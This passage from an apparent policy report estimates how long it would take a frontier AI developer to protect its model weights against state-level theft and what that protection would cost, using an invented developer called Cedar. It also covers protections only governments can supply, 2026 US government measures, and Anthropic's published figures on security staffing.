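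People also disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would give a country time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to race. He assumes that AI will at some point improve very quickly. If progress stays gradual, a four-month lead is an ordinary commercial advantage, and SL5 would be an expensive way to keep it.

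### How long protection takes

The usual estimate for reaching SL5 is five years. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which draws on an interview with two of the RAND study's authors, reports that it could take that long to deploy the necessary measures, such as completely isolated networks for training and research, and confidential-computing hardware designed for model weights. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said some of the research and development might take up to five years, and hoped someone would prove that estimate wrong. The five-year figure is a rough estimate from 2024, and no published construction schedule supports it.

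Five years from mid-2024 is mid-2029, which is close to the SL5 Task Force's current target of 2028 or 2029. But the five years begin only when someone starts the work. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years, by May 2028.

Spending more does little to shorten some delays, most clearly with chips, because chip makers have to design the security features in from the start. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before paying for the next, but it advises a company that must climb several levels within a few years to start early on the slowest measures from the higher levels.

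AI developers expect their products to improve faster than this. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, who thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help. Companies that need investors have an incentive to predict that such advances are close. But a company that plans its research around 2028 has no obvious reason to plan its security around a later date.

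### A target that becomes more valuable

The level of protection a developer needs can also rise while it is building its defenses, because AI helps attackers. RAND observed in 2024 that language models were already automating spearphishing, the sending of deceptive messages written for a particular victim. The Cipher Brief warns that models with advanced hacking skills could help Chinese hackers find zero-days and write malware that evades detection. A state that stole such a model could use it to steal later models.

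AI also produces new things worth stealing, such as the encryption discoveries mentioned earlier. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) called these discoveries, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA told agencies with national security systems to upgrade to quantum-resistant encryption, and to isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix immediately. Its joint statement with two other US offices used milder language.

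The public knows little about the discoveries. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that companies privately disclosed the weaknesses to the government. A US official would not say which companies had found them, but said they differed from the highly theoretical findings Anthropic had published that week. Gupta credits OpenAI and Anthropic with software that can break some encryption standards, but the official's refusal to name any companies is a reason to treat this claim with caution.

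Accounts also differ on whether the NSA warned about theft. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports an NSA warning that an adversary who obtained the discoveries, by theft or by its own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. CBS News raises the risk of theft without attributing it to the NSA. The danger is plausible either way, because intelligence services already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and a stolen method could decrypt messages they collected years ago.

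Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies must secure their models as national security assets. He is not a neutral observer, since he leads the SL5 Task Force with Thiergart. But the episode does support him on one point, since a model that seemed to need only moderate protection can suddenly find something that a foreign government would pay a great deal for.

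Such a finding might even weaken the defences around the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want links between secure sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. This helps if one device is faulty, but not if both use an encryption method the attacker has learned to break.

### A worked timeline

Cedar is an invented developer, and all its dates are illustrative. In January 2028, it expects to have a model that can do most of its AI research, and it judges that such a model needs SL5. It starts work on reaching SL5 in January 2027.

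Cedar spends a year agreeing on security features with a chip maker, which then takes two years to design and manufacture the chips, so they arrive in January 2030. The secure building takes two and a half years and is ready in July 2029, and staff vetting finishes before that. Cedar needs another six months after the chips arrive to install and test everything, so it reaches SL5 in July 2030. Its time gap is two and a half years. Paying the builders to finish six months early would not shorten the gap, because Cedar would still have to wait for the chips.

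Cedar's lead time, from starting work to reaching SL5, is three and a half years. The table compares this with the five-year estimate, assuming work starts in January 2027, for three dates on which Cedar might need SL5.

| Date Cedar needs SL5 | Time gap with a lead time of 3.5 years | Time gap with a lead time of 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| January 2030 | 6 months | 2 years |
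| January 2032 | None; ready 18 months early | None; ready on the day |

The size of the gap depends more on the forecast of AI progress than on the engineering estimate. If automated research arrives in 2028, the gap is years long under either estimate, but if it arrives in 2032, there is no gap, provided that Cedar starts now.

During the gap, Cedar can use the model with too little protection or hold it back and risk losing its lead. Aschenbrenner predicted that the whole American industry would face this choice. The new site will also never protect the model that prompted Cedar to build it. If Cedar released that model in January 2028 and open-weight developers were still four months behind, anyone could download an equivalent by May 2028, more than two years before the site opened. The site would protect the models Cedar trains in 2030, and Cedar has to pay for the site before knowing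 what those models can do.

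## What state-level protection would cost

How much Cedar would have to pay is largely guesswork, because there appears to be no published estimate of what SL4 or SL5 would cost a frontier developer per year. RAND's 2024 study and the SL5 Standard list the measures a developer needs, but not what they would cost.

The closest figure to a total cost is in Nevo's proposal for a national SL5 programme, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Nevo writes that building full-scale, government-owned SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding", but does not explain how the figure was derived, how many sites it covers or over what period.

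The sum presumably includes the data centres, with their chips and power supply. If so, most of it would pay for computing power rather than security. For example, if a facility costs $30 billion and security adds 10 per cent to the ordinary price, security accounts for about $2.7 billion. A developer might have spent the other $27.3 billion on computing anyway.

### A formula for the yearly cost

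Without a published total, the cost has to be built up from its parts:

C = staff + p × K + D + s × R

- Staff is the yearly cost of everyone who works on security.
- K is the yearly cost of the computing that handles sensitive models, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. The security premium p is the fraction that protection adds to it.
- D is the yearly cost of developing hardware and software that the developer needs but cannot yet buy.
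- R is the yearly research budget, and s is the share of research output lost to security restrictions.

Cedar is again the example, and its figures are still illustrative. It has 3,000 employees and spends $10 billion a year on research, including computing. It owns $10 billion of computing equipment for its sensitive models, which it replaces every five years, so K is $2 billion a year.

### Security staff

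Several rules in the SL5 Standard require a lot of people. Thiergart and colleagues want two people with the highest internal clearance to be present in each protected zone at all times. If a zone operates around the clock, filling both places for the 168 hours in a week takes 8.4 people working 40 hours each, or about ten allowing for holidays and illness. Someone with that clearance must also continuously escort anyone without it, including a supplier's repair technician.

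Guards must also be close enough to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away. The developer must rescreen its staff every 18 months at the lowest sensitivity level and every 13 months at the highest. Even at the slower rate, Cedar would have to carry out 2,000 screenings a year.

If Cedar employs 400 engineers, investigators and other specialists at $600,000 each a year at SL5, and 300 guards and escorts at $200,000 each, these staff will cost $300 million a year. The assumed figure for SL4 is $200 million. Staffing is probably the easiest cost to estimate, because Cedar already pays people to do similar jobs.

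### Isolated computing sites

The premium p covers the difference between an ordinary data centre and a protected one. In the SL5 Standard, the walls, floor and ceiling of a protected zone form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. The zone has shielding against radio signals, interlocking doors, and a power supply conditioned so that nobody can work out from the power line what the computers are doing. All equipment must use wired connections.

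The premium for state-level protection depends on when the owner decides to pay it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to achieve it. A developer that already has its data centres may therefore face a much higher premium than one still drawing up plans.

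The cost also depends on how much computing needs protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that only run finished models (inference). RAND thinks developers could build such sites now with proven technology, including links that let data flow in only one direction. This partly answers whether inference could continue at all at SL5, a question Thiergart left open in May 2025. But the sites would have fixed software and limited connections, so they would suit a government emergency service better than a research team that changes its code every day.

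Training needs a larger K. The SL5 Standard requires staff to carry large transfers between Weight Enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training a model across several sites infeasible. A developer whose chips are spread over three sites might have to build a fourth site large enough for the whole training run, and its p could be far above 10 per cent.

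Shielding could also cost money by delaying a data centre's opening. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its total value. That estimate concerns delays from permits and grid connections, but a data centre delayed by shielding would also earn nothing while it sat idle. If Cedar's computing draws 250 megawatts and shielding delays the opening by six months, the loss at the same rate would be about $625 million, or $125 million a year spread over five years.

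Cedar's totals leave out this delay. They assume a premium of 10 per cent for SL5 ($200 million a year) and 5 per cent for SL4 ($100 million a year). There seems to be no published measurement of p to check either assumption against.

### Hardware and software still to be developed

Some of what SL5 requires is not available to buy. Nevo's list includes AI chips that resist attacks on their electrical and electromagnetic signals, tools that replace insecure parts of a program without changing what it does, and mathematical proof methods that a company can use without specialists. Nevo wants hardware research to continue at least until engineers have tested the technology in realistic conditions. A developer would still have to pay to turn it into a product.

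Software could be the larger cost. According to IFP, the leading laboratories can have billions of lines of code. At an assumed $1 a line, reviewing a billion lines once would cost $1 billion. SL5's limits on outside suppliers would also affect many programs. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* guesses that a list of all the software used by researchers at a frontier developer would be longer than the article itself.

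Thiergart proposes making the systems radically simpler. A developer that removes most of its software has much less to check, but its researchers lose tools they use. This would lower D and raise s.

D also depends on who pays. Once a chip maker has designed a tamper-resistant chip, every developer can buy it. Brundage wants governments and companies to share such costs and publish what they learn, and he says nobody knows how quickly the price of protecting weights would fall with experience. If Cedar alone pays $1 billion over five years, D is $200 million a year, but if five developers split the cost, D is $40 million a year for each. The example assumes that Cedar pays alone for SL5, and that SL4 costs $50 million a year because it relies more on existing products.

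### Research lost to restrictions

Brundage thinks security burdens AI companies much more by slowing them down than through what they have to buy. Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that it would be extremely hard to persuade engineers to move to data centres in the desert. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow model development. None of them gives a measured value for s.

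The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, bans interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves, which would slow some research. Someone studying the inner workings of a model normally changes a line of code, runs it, looks at the result and changes another line. Inside an enclave, they would have to wait for each version to be tested and signed before running it. The wider SL5 Network allows faster experiments, so the rule mainly affects people whose work needs direct access to the weights.

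Suppose 200 of Cedar's 1,000 researchers need that access, and each loses one hour of an eight-hour day to waiting, or 12.5 per cent of their time. If the other 800 work as before, Cedar loses 2.5 per cent of its researchers' time. But if the 200 are preparing a training run that everyone else is waiting for, the whole research programme may slow by 12.5 per cent. The same delay can therefore produce values of s that differ by a factor of five, and a survey of hours lost would not show which was right.

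Protecting algorithmic secrets as well would probably raise s further, as work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggests. But some measures don't slow employees down. Brundage's example is single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many systems and is both safer and more convenient.

Automation could change s in either direction. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected about 2,000 employees at the leading American developer to have access to its most important recent secrets through 2026. In the scenario, that number falls to 200 during 2027 and then to about 100, partly because AI systems have taken over much of the research. Shutting out a researcher costs less if an AI does most of the work. But automated researchers need to exchange a lot of data, so capping what may leave an enclave could cost more than it would with human researchers.

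The product s × R values lost research at what the developer paid for it. This is probably too low for a company in a close race, where a result that comes six months late may be worth very little. Making up the loss also costs slightly more than s × R. If Cedar loses 20 per cent of its output, it needs a research budget of $12.5 billion to restore it, which is $2.5 billion extra rather than $2 billion.

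### Cedar's bill

Staff, the computing premium, and development together cost Cedar $350 million a year at SL4 and $700 million at SL5. The table adds the cost of lost research for s from 1 to 20 per cent.

| Research output lost (s) | Cost of lost research | Total at SL4 | Total at SL5 | Lost research as share of SL5 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $450 million | $800 million | 13% |
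| 2% | $200 million | $550 million | $900 million | 22% |
| 5% | $500 million | $850 million | $1.2 billion | 42% |
| 10% | $1 billion | $1.35 billion | $1.7 billion | 59% |
| 20% | $2 billion | $2.35 billion | $2.7 billion | 74% |

The lost research costs more than everything else combined once s exceeds 3.5 per cent at SL4 or 7 per cent at SL5. Moving from SL4 to SL5 adds $350 million a year if s stays the same, whereas raising s from 5 to 10 per cent adds $500 million. SL4 with clumsy restrictions could therefore cost more than SL5 with well-designed ones.

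This result depends on Cedar's large research budget. Lost research costs more than the other items combined when s is greater than (staff + p × K + D) / R. If the premium on computing were 50 per cent instead of 10, p × K would be $1 billion and the threshold for s at SL5 would rise to 15 per cent. A firm that has to abandon existing data centres might face a premium that high, and construction could then cost it more than lost research time.

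The formula also affects how to calculate the resource gap. Suppose Cedar now spends $300 million a year on security and loses 2 per cent of its research, worth $200 million, to existing restrictions. If SL5 would cost it $1.7 billion, subtracting only the security budget gives a gap of $1.4 billion. A like-for-like comparison also subtracts the research it already loses, giving a gap of $1.2 billion. Of that, $400 million is new spending on staff, sites and development. The other $800 million is additional lost research, which would not appear in a security budget. Two careful analysts could therefore publish gaps for the same company that differ by a factor of three, depending on whether they count lost research.

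### What governments pay to guard secrets

Official budgets offer a rough check on the first three terms. For fiscal year 2025, the US government requested about $1.2 billion for Defense Nuclear Security, the programme that protects its nuclear weapons laboratories and factories. The programme pays for armed guards, fences, sensors, staff vetting and tracking nuclear material. A separate request of roughly $650 million covered information technology and cybersecurity, so it includes ordinary computing as well as protection.

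The nuclear figure is a poor guide to what an AI developer would need to spend, because much of it pays for defence against people storming a building or stealing plutonium. Someone stealing model weights may never come near the site. The nuclear sites also cover large areas, so part of their cost comes from securing long perimeters. The figure leaves out the cost of the intelligence agencies that warn these sites of threats, which other budgets cover.

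The second comparison is with classified work. The Information Security Oversight Office, the federal body that oversees the classification system, estimated that the system cost government and contractors a combined $18 billion or so in fiscal year 2017. This includes vetting people, guarding buildings, protecting computer systems, training staff, and classifying and declassifying documents.

About four million people were eligible for access to classified information at the time, so the cost was roughly $4,500 per person. At that rate, protecting Cedar's 3,000 employees would cost $13.5 million a year, less than a twentieth of its assumed staff bill for SL5. The average is low because many people with a clearance rarely see anything secret, and because the government spreads the cost of its systems over millions of people. Such spending did not make the government safe either, since Chinese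 hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management, as Brundage recalls.

Neither official figure includes the cost of slower work. When an engineer at a weapons laboratory spends a day waiting for an escort, the accounts record the lost day as engineering. The comparisons make it plausible that direct protection could cost a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but they can't be used to estimate s.

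### Why the attacker's budget is a poor guide

RAND's figure of up to $1 billion covers a single OC5 operation lasting several years, while the defender pays C every year and has to withstand every service that tries. The defender also has to cover every likely route, at every site and for every employee, because the attacker can choose the cheapest one. Dean thought even a fairly amateur attempt, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, might obtain important methods from an American developer. If Cedar doubles its sensitive computing, p × K doubles, though stealing the weights may cost no more. The imbalance sometimes favours the defender, since withdrawing access from people who don't need it costs almost nothing and can force an attacker to look for a far more expensive route.

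A better guide to spending is the expected loss that protection prevents. Protection is worth buying if

(P₀ − P₁) × L > C

where P₀ and P₁ are the yearly chances of a theft without and with the extra protection, L is the loss from a theft, and C is here the added yearly cost of that protection. The attacker's budget matters only insofar as it changes the two probabilities.

Suppose SL5 would reduce Cedar's yearly risk of theft from 20 to 5 per cent, and a theft would cost the United States $20 billion, including $5 billion for Cedar. The protection would then be worth $3 billion a year to the country and $750 million to Cedar. Closing the $1.2 billion like-for-like gap calculated above would therefore be worthwhile for the country but would lose Cedar money. IFP and IAPS expect private companies to underinvest in security for this reason.

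## What developers cannot buy for themselves

Some protection against state attackers depends on things nobody sells, such as intelligence agencies' secrets and the power to arrest people. A government subsidy could fix Cedar's underinvestment by paying it for the benefit to everyone else, but Cedar couldn't use the money to buy these things. A developer has to find substitutes for them, and some substitutes are much better than others.

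### A recorder behind the television

According to prosecutors in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. They say someone had hidden the device in toilet paper about two days earlier and encrypted its contents. Prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in that room. No court has yet ruled on the charge.

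OpenAI did much of the investigation itself. A specialist team found the recorder while searching the room for surveillance equipment, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) quotes the company as saying it used its own AI models to study the device and identify the employee who planted it. OpenAI also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

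OpenAI then needed the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. The company had reduced his access in stages and timed his dismissal to avoid disrupting the investigation. Only the authorities could detain him or compel others to hand over evidence.

The case does not establish who, if anyone, was meant to receive the recordings. The FBI's director called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, but the charge is intercepting conversations, which prosecutors can prove without showing any link to a foreign state. The answer would matter to other developers, since a foreign intelligence service that had one agent at OpenAI might well have others elsewhere, but a company has no lawful way to read that service's messages to find out.

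### Warning and testing

Intelligence agencies may sometimes learn which developer a foreign service has chosen to target, which employee it hopes to recruit, or which software flaw it plans to use. A developer with that warning can focus on a current threat, whereas RAND's benchmarks only describe what to prepare for in general. Agencies normally share the details only with people who hold a security clearance, because a careless recipient could reveal how the agency got the information.

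Developers can buy threat intelligence from security firms, which see attacks on many customers, and can compare notes with competitors. Both work best against methods that someone has already detected. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said that most state attacks go undetected. His evidence is that most of the targets listed in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of breaches. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, which would pool threat information from several organisations. This could help if government agencies contributed something the companies didn't already know.

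Testing has a similar limitation. A developer can hire former government hackers, let them try to enter its buildings and buy them a few zero-days. But commercial testers can't tap a supplier's phones or threaten an employee's family, and they don't have a state's stockpile of zero-days. IFP therefore wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception. The testers would also receive an ordinary employee's login details, to see how much damage a disloyal employee could do.

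AI may be making developers better at testing software themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have released systems that can find software flaws at scale, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. A developer can use its best model to test its own network before anyone else has access to the model, but this won't reveal whether someone has bribed a person with access to the building, such as a cleaner.

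### Vetting and watching staff

Government investigators can check a candidate's answers against intelligence files, and can ask about debts, relationships and foreign contacts. A private employer mostly checks past jobs, qualifications and criminal records, and US law bars most private employers from using polygraph tests. A developer can't buy security clearances for its staff, because the government normally grants them only to people who need to see its secrets.

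Clearances also fit the industry badly. Thiergart thinks the US process is too slow for AI companies. Clearances are also normally open only to US citizens, so requiring one would have excluded many innocent employees as well as the engineer in the OpenAI case. IFP instead proposes a separate screening process, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA would develop with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. This process might need exceptions to employment law, and IFP sees a precedent for them in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules.

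Vetting also creates records that attackers can steal, as the breach of the Office of Personnel Management showed. Ladish said that the CIA kept its officers' records elsewhere, but that China could identify officers posing as diplomats because their names were missing from files that should have included every diplomat. A similar database of AI researchers would give a foreign intelligence service a list of people to approach and details of their debts.

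Thiergart's alternative is what security engineers call compensating controls, measures that make up for a control the company can't use. One example is the two-person rule in the SL5 Standard, which works much better for weights than for algorithmic secrets, because researchers have to know the secrets to use them.

Counterintelligence officers look for the foreign intelligence service behind a disloyal employee. They can follow its officers, trace its payments and turn its agents against it. A developer's insider-threat team can see what people do on its network and in its buildings, but not whom they meet outside work. The FBI's capacity is also limited. Its former director Christopher Wray, whom Arnold quotes, said it opened a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours.

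### Rooms, chips and punishment

The OpenAI search shows how far a private company can get in protecting its rooms. After about two days, its team found a device that Engadget calls homemade. A top-priority state operation could instead build a microphone into the television before delivery. Government inspectors who accredit rooms for secret conversations are more likely to recognize such equipment, because their colleagues study it and in some cases build it.

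Anyone can buy thick walls, radio shielding and regular searches, but an agency normally accredits a room only if it will hold classified information. A developer without cleared staff and an accredited room can't keep a classified warning on its premises, so an offer of warnings alone would be of little use to it.

Developers have more influence over chips because they buy so many. They can write security features into contracts, order jointly with competitors and take samples apart. Google designs its own AI chips, so it can specify their features, although it still relies on outside manufacturers. But a buyer can't ban a suspect component from the country, and may not learn that an intelligence agency suspects it. Thiergart thinks moving the supply chain to the United States in time is unrealistic.

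IFP wants the Commerce Department to trace AI components from factory to data centre, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with them. It also suggests a list of trusted suppliers and a reserve of critical parts, like the national oil reserve. The government already has some of the missing technology. IFP notes that the United States has withheld certain techniques for tamper-resistant hardware because they are sensitive, and it wants agencies to license or release what they can.

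The state can also punish thieves. A developer can dismiss an employee, sue a competitor or close a customer's account, but it can't arrest anyone or freeze a foreign company's assets. US law forbids developers from breaking into a thief's computers and deleting the stolen copy.

Governments have more aggressive options. The Pentagon set up an office in April 2026 to supply tools for covertly sabotaging foreign technology, according to officials who spoke to Politico, cited in TechRadar's *The Pentagon has a covert tech sabotage agency*. In principle, a state could use such tools against a programme running stolen weights. Arnold objects that US policy already relies too much on catching spies after they have got in. His objection is strongest for weights, because an arrest can't bring back a file already copied abroad.

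The table brings these elements together. Nobody has measured how well the substitutes work, so the last column is a judgement.

| Element | What it does | Why money alone does not obtain it | Best private substitute | How far the substitute reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified warning | Tells a developer who is targeting it and how | Agencies protect their sources and share details only with cleared people | Commercial threat intelligence; sharing among developers | Good for known methods; poor for new operations |
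| Background investigation and clearance | Finds foreign ties, debts and other pressure points | Only the state has the files and grants clearances | Commercial checks; tight access limits; two-person approval | Fairly far for weights; not far for secrets |
| Counterintelligence | Finds the service behind a recruited or coerced employee | Requires surveillance and investigative powers | Insider-threat team; staff reporting of approaches | Covers behaviour at work; little beyond it |
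| Accredited rooms and equipment | Show that a space meets government standards against eavesdropping | Agencies accredit space for classified work and keep some knowledge secret | Shielded rooms; specialist searches | Far against simple devices; unknown against a state's best |
| State-grade testing | Reveals how defences fail against methods states really use | Some methods are secret, and many are illegal for a company | Elite commercial testers; the developer's own AI models | Far for software; partial for buildings and people |
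| Influence over supply chains | Finds or excludes compromised parts; shapes chip design | Requires intelligence, trade powers and access to foreign suppliers | Contract terms; joint orders; own chip designs; sampling | Far for design features; not far for hidden tampering |
| Arrest, sanctions and retaliation | Stop known agents and make theft costlier for the thief | The law reserves these powers for the state | Dismissal, lawsuits and account closures | Covers employees and firms within reach of the courts; barely touches a foreign service |

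### What the US government has offered

By late 2026, the US government had become more involved with frontier developers, but mostly to address the harm their models could do to others. The main official document is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. One of its aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it sets no security level for developers to reach and does not provide them with clearances, accredited rooms or state-grade tests.

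In the order, Trump told agencies to create a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Straits Times reports that the administration has since set up such a group. Developers benefit, like other users of the software, because spies can no longer use the fixed flaws. But the group shares information about flaws, so a developer would still not learn from it which foreign intelligence service had targeted it.

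Trump also ordered a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Developers may give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The order calls for safeguards against leaks and disloyal insiders, but these apply to the government's handling of the models. The safeguards are needed because each copy held outside the developer's network is another that could be stolen.

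Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). He did not confirm whether the early-access scheme was fully running, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), which also describes a separate June directive telling defence and intelligence agencies to work more closely with industry and get the best models to their staff quickly. The agencies best placed to help protect the models are therefore also keen to use them.

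The White House now officially calls AI "super intelligence". On 4 October, Trump announced another federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the federal role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). That makes the report due around the beginning of February 2027. The force is also expected to examine how companies report AI-related breaches and how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Later in October, the NSA (2026) announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center had joined other agencies in publishing advice on preparing for incidents. This advice is useful, but it is public, so attackers can read it as easily as companies can.

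The clearest direct help is still the FBI's work in the OpenAI case, which began after the company had found the recorder by itself.

### A national programme

IFP proposes much more. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead a two-to-three-year, government-wide effort to make SL5 possible, and nearly every element in the table would have an agency responsible for it. The intelligence agencies would report regularly on threats to AI systems and speed up security clearances for key people in industry. Employees who received threats would know whom to call, and some might eventually get special protection.

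For buildings, IFP proposes working in stages. Agencies would first study whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted. They would then fund small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that was found to need SL5 only after it was trained, the problem Cedar faced in the earlier timeline. Full-scale sites would come last. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them much as they run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

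The stated aim is "optionality", meaning the country could switch to SL5 quickly if it decided it had to. IFP argues that developing the tools doesn't slow AI research. That is true, but the restrictions would slow research once developers adopted them, and IFP leaves open the hardest decision, which is whether the government should require adoption, reward it or leave it voluntary. Thiergart suggests rewards such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for developers that reach a given security level.

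Under the voluntary scheme in the June order, developers submit models to the government for testing. Even if an agency carried out the order perfectly, it could learn how dangerous a model is without learning whether a foreign service could steal it. IFP's quarterly exercises would examine that risk by having government hackers test the developers' defenses.

### How much the companies could do alone

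Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, puts more of the responsibility on the companies. She told the Financial Times, as quoted by Gupta, that they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Brianna Rosen, who now directs research at the think tank IAPS, according to World Journal, argues in the same Financial Times report that the companies need more government support, including classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

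The two positions are compatible. Rosen's own list of necessary changes includes isolating systems and limiting employees' access, and a company can do both without government power. It needs help mainly with parts of the third item, tighter control of suppliers. Companies probably hold back on the other two because these changes would slow their work, which Rosen also mentions. A classified briefing might persuade executives to accept the slowdown, but it would not reduce it.

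Ladish thinks commercial incentives might get AI companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. He guesses that SL5 would take about a third of a company's entire budget, though he describes this estimate as poorly calibrated. A requirement on every company, which Neuberger wants, would keep a company from falling behind its American competitors because it paid for security, but it could still fall behind foreign ones.

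Others worry about the effects of state involvement. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and called for closer collaboration with industry to counter China (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). Secrecy is another concern, as the White House does not plan to publish the details of its framework for testing models. Semafor's *View* reports that AI safety advocates have criticised this, but defends some secrecy because the tests could give the government a head start in offensive hacking. That defence is awkward for developers, because an agency that knows of a flaw in their software may prefer to keep it secret for its own operations.

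State involvement does not guarantee good security either. Ladish's main example is the F-35 fighter, whose designs alone cost more than $50 billion by his account. China stole many of them by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from one company to the next, even though the US government had every reason to protect the aircraft and all the powers in the table. A national AI programme would have a similar weakness because it would rely on chip makers, cloud providers and construction firms.

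### The part of the gap that money cannot close

Government-only elements change how to read a level gap. Let SL private be the highest level a developer could reach without government help, whatever it spent. If that level lies between the one attained and the one needed, then

Level gap = (SL needed − SL private) + (SL private − SL attained)

Underspending can explain only the second bracket. Suppose Cedar needs SL5 and is at SL3. Thiergart says that SL5, unlike SL4 and below, requires coordination between industry and government. If so, SL private is at most 4, and at least one of Cedar's two missing levels depends on the government. If SL4 also turned out to require classified help, SL private would be 3, and Cedar could not reach either level through private spending alone. No developer is known to have tried every protection money can buy, so nobody has tested whether SL private is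 3 or 4.

The resource gap needs the same correction. Cedar's like-for-like gap for SL5 was $1.2 billion a year, assuming that it loses 10 per cent of its research to restrictions. On the same assumption, its gap for SL4 is $850 million ($1.35 billion minus the $500 million it already bears). If Cedar can't go beyond SL4 on its own, the remaining $350 million of the SL5 gap shouldn't be counted as underspending. The government would also have its own costs, so the full national cost of SL5 would be higher than either figure.

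Without government help, the extra $350 million would leave Cedar at SL4, but it could still reduce the risk of theft. If it cut the yearly risk by 3 percentage points, it would save the country an expected $600 million a year but Cedar only $150 million, given the losses assumed earlier ($20 billion for the country, including $5 billion for Cedar).

The ceiling could also rise if agencies began testing developers' defences and warning them about attacks, because a company could then reach a higher level without spending much more itself. But the correction is an excuse only for developers that have already done what they can. Alder, the invented firm at SL2, still lets several hundred researchers read its weights directly, and it could end that access on its own.

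## What is public about security budgets and staff

Calculating a real developer's resource gap requires S, its current yearly spending on security. S was an assumption for Cedar, but the public figures for real companies are a mixture of staff percentages, transfers and pledges that count different things. Most of the usable figures come from Anthropic. It has published staffing figures since 2024, and on 26 October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company's finances to potential buyers of its shares.

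### Anthropic's security staff

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team in 2022 was two people working part-time, himself and Ben Mann. By February 2024, he said, it had grown to "a few dozen" people under Jason Clinton and was due to double soon. Ladish had left the company in 2022, so he knew the later figure only as an outsider.

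In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024), Anthropic reported that "around 8%" of all its employees worked in "security-adjacent areas" and said it expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. It did not give its total number of employees, so the number of people in these areas cannot be calculated from this figure alone. It also did not define "security-adjacent". The term would surely cover an engineer who builds the system for granting temporary access to the model weights, but it might not cover one who keeps customers' data private.

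The most specific number comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0 of its safety framework. The company expected its ASL-3 Security Standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work", but did not promise to employ that many people. The same forecast appears in version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, which is separate from RAND's.

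Anthropic's staffing forecast of 5 to 10 per cent is for its ASL-3 standard, not for state-level protection. ASL-3 covers criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or by recruiting an employee. In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, but it left the staffing range unchanged. Version 2.2 mentions a higher standard, ASL-4, that would protect weights from state-level adversaries, but Anthropic gave no staffing figure for it.

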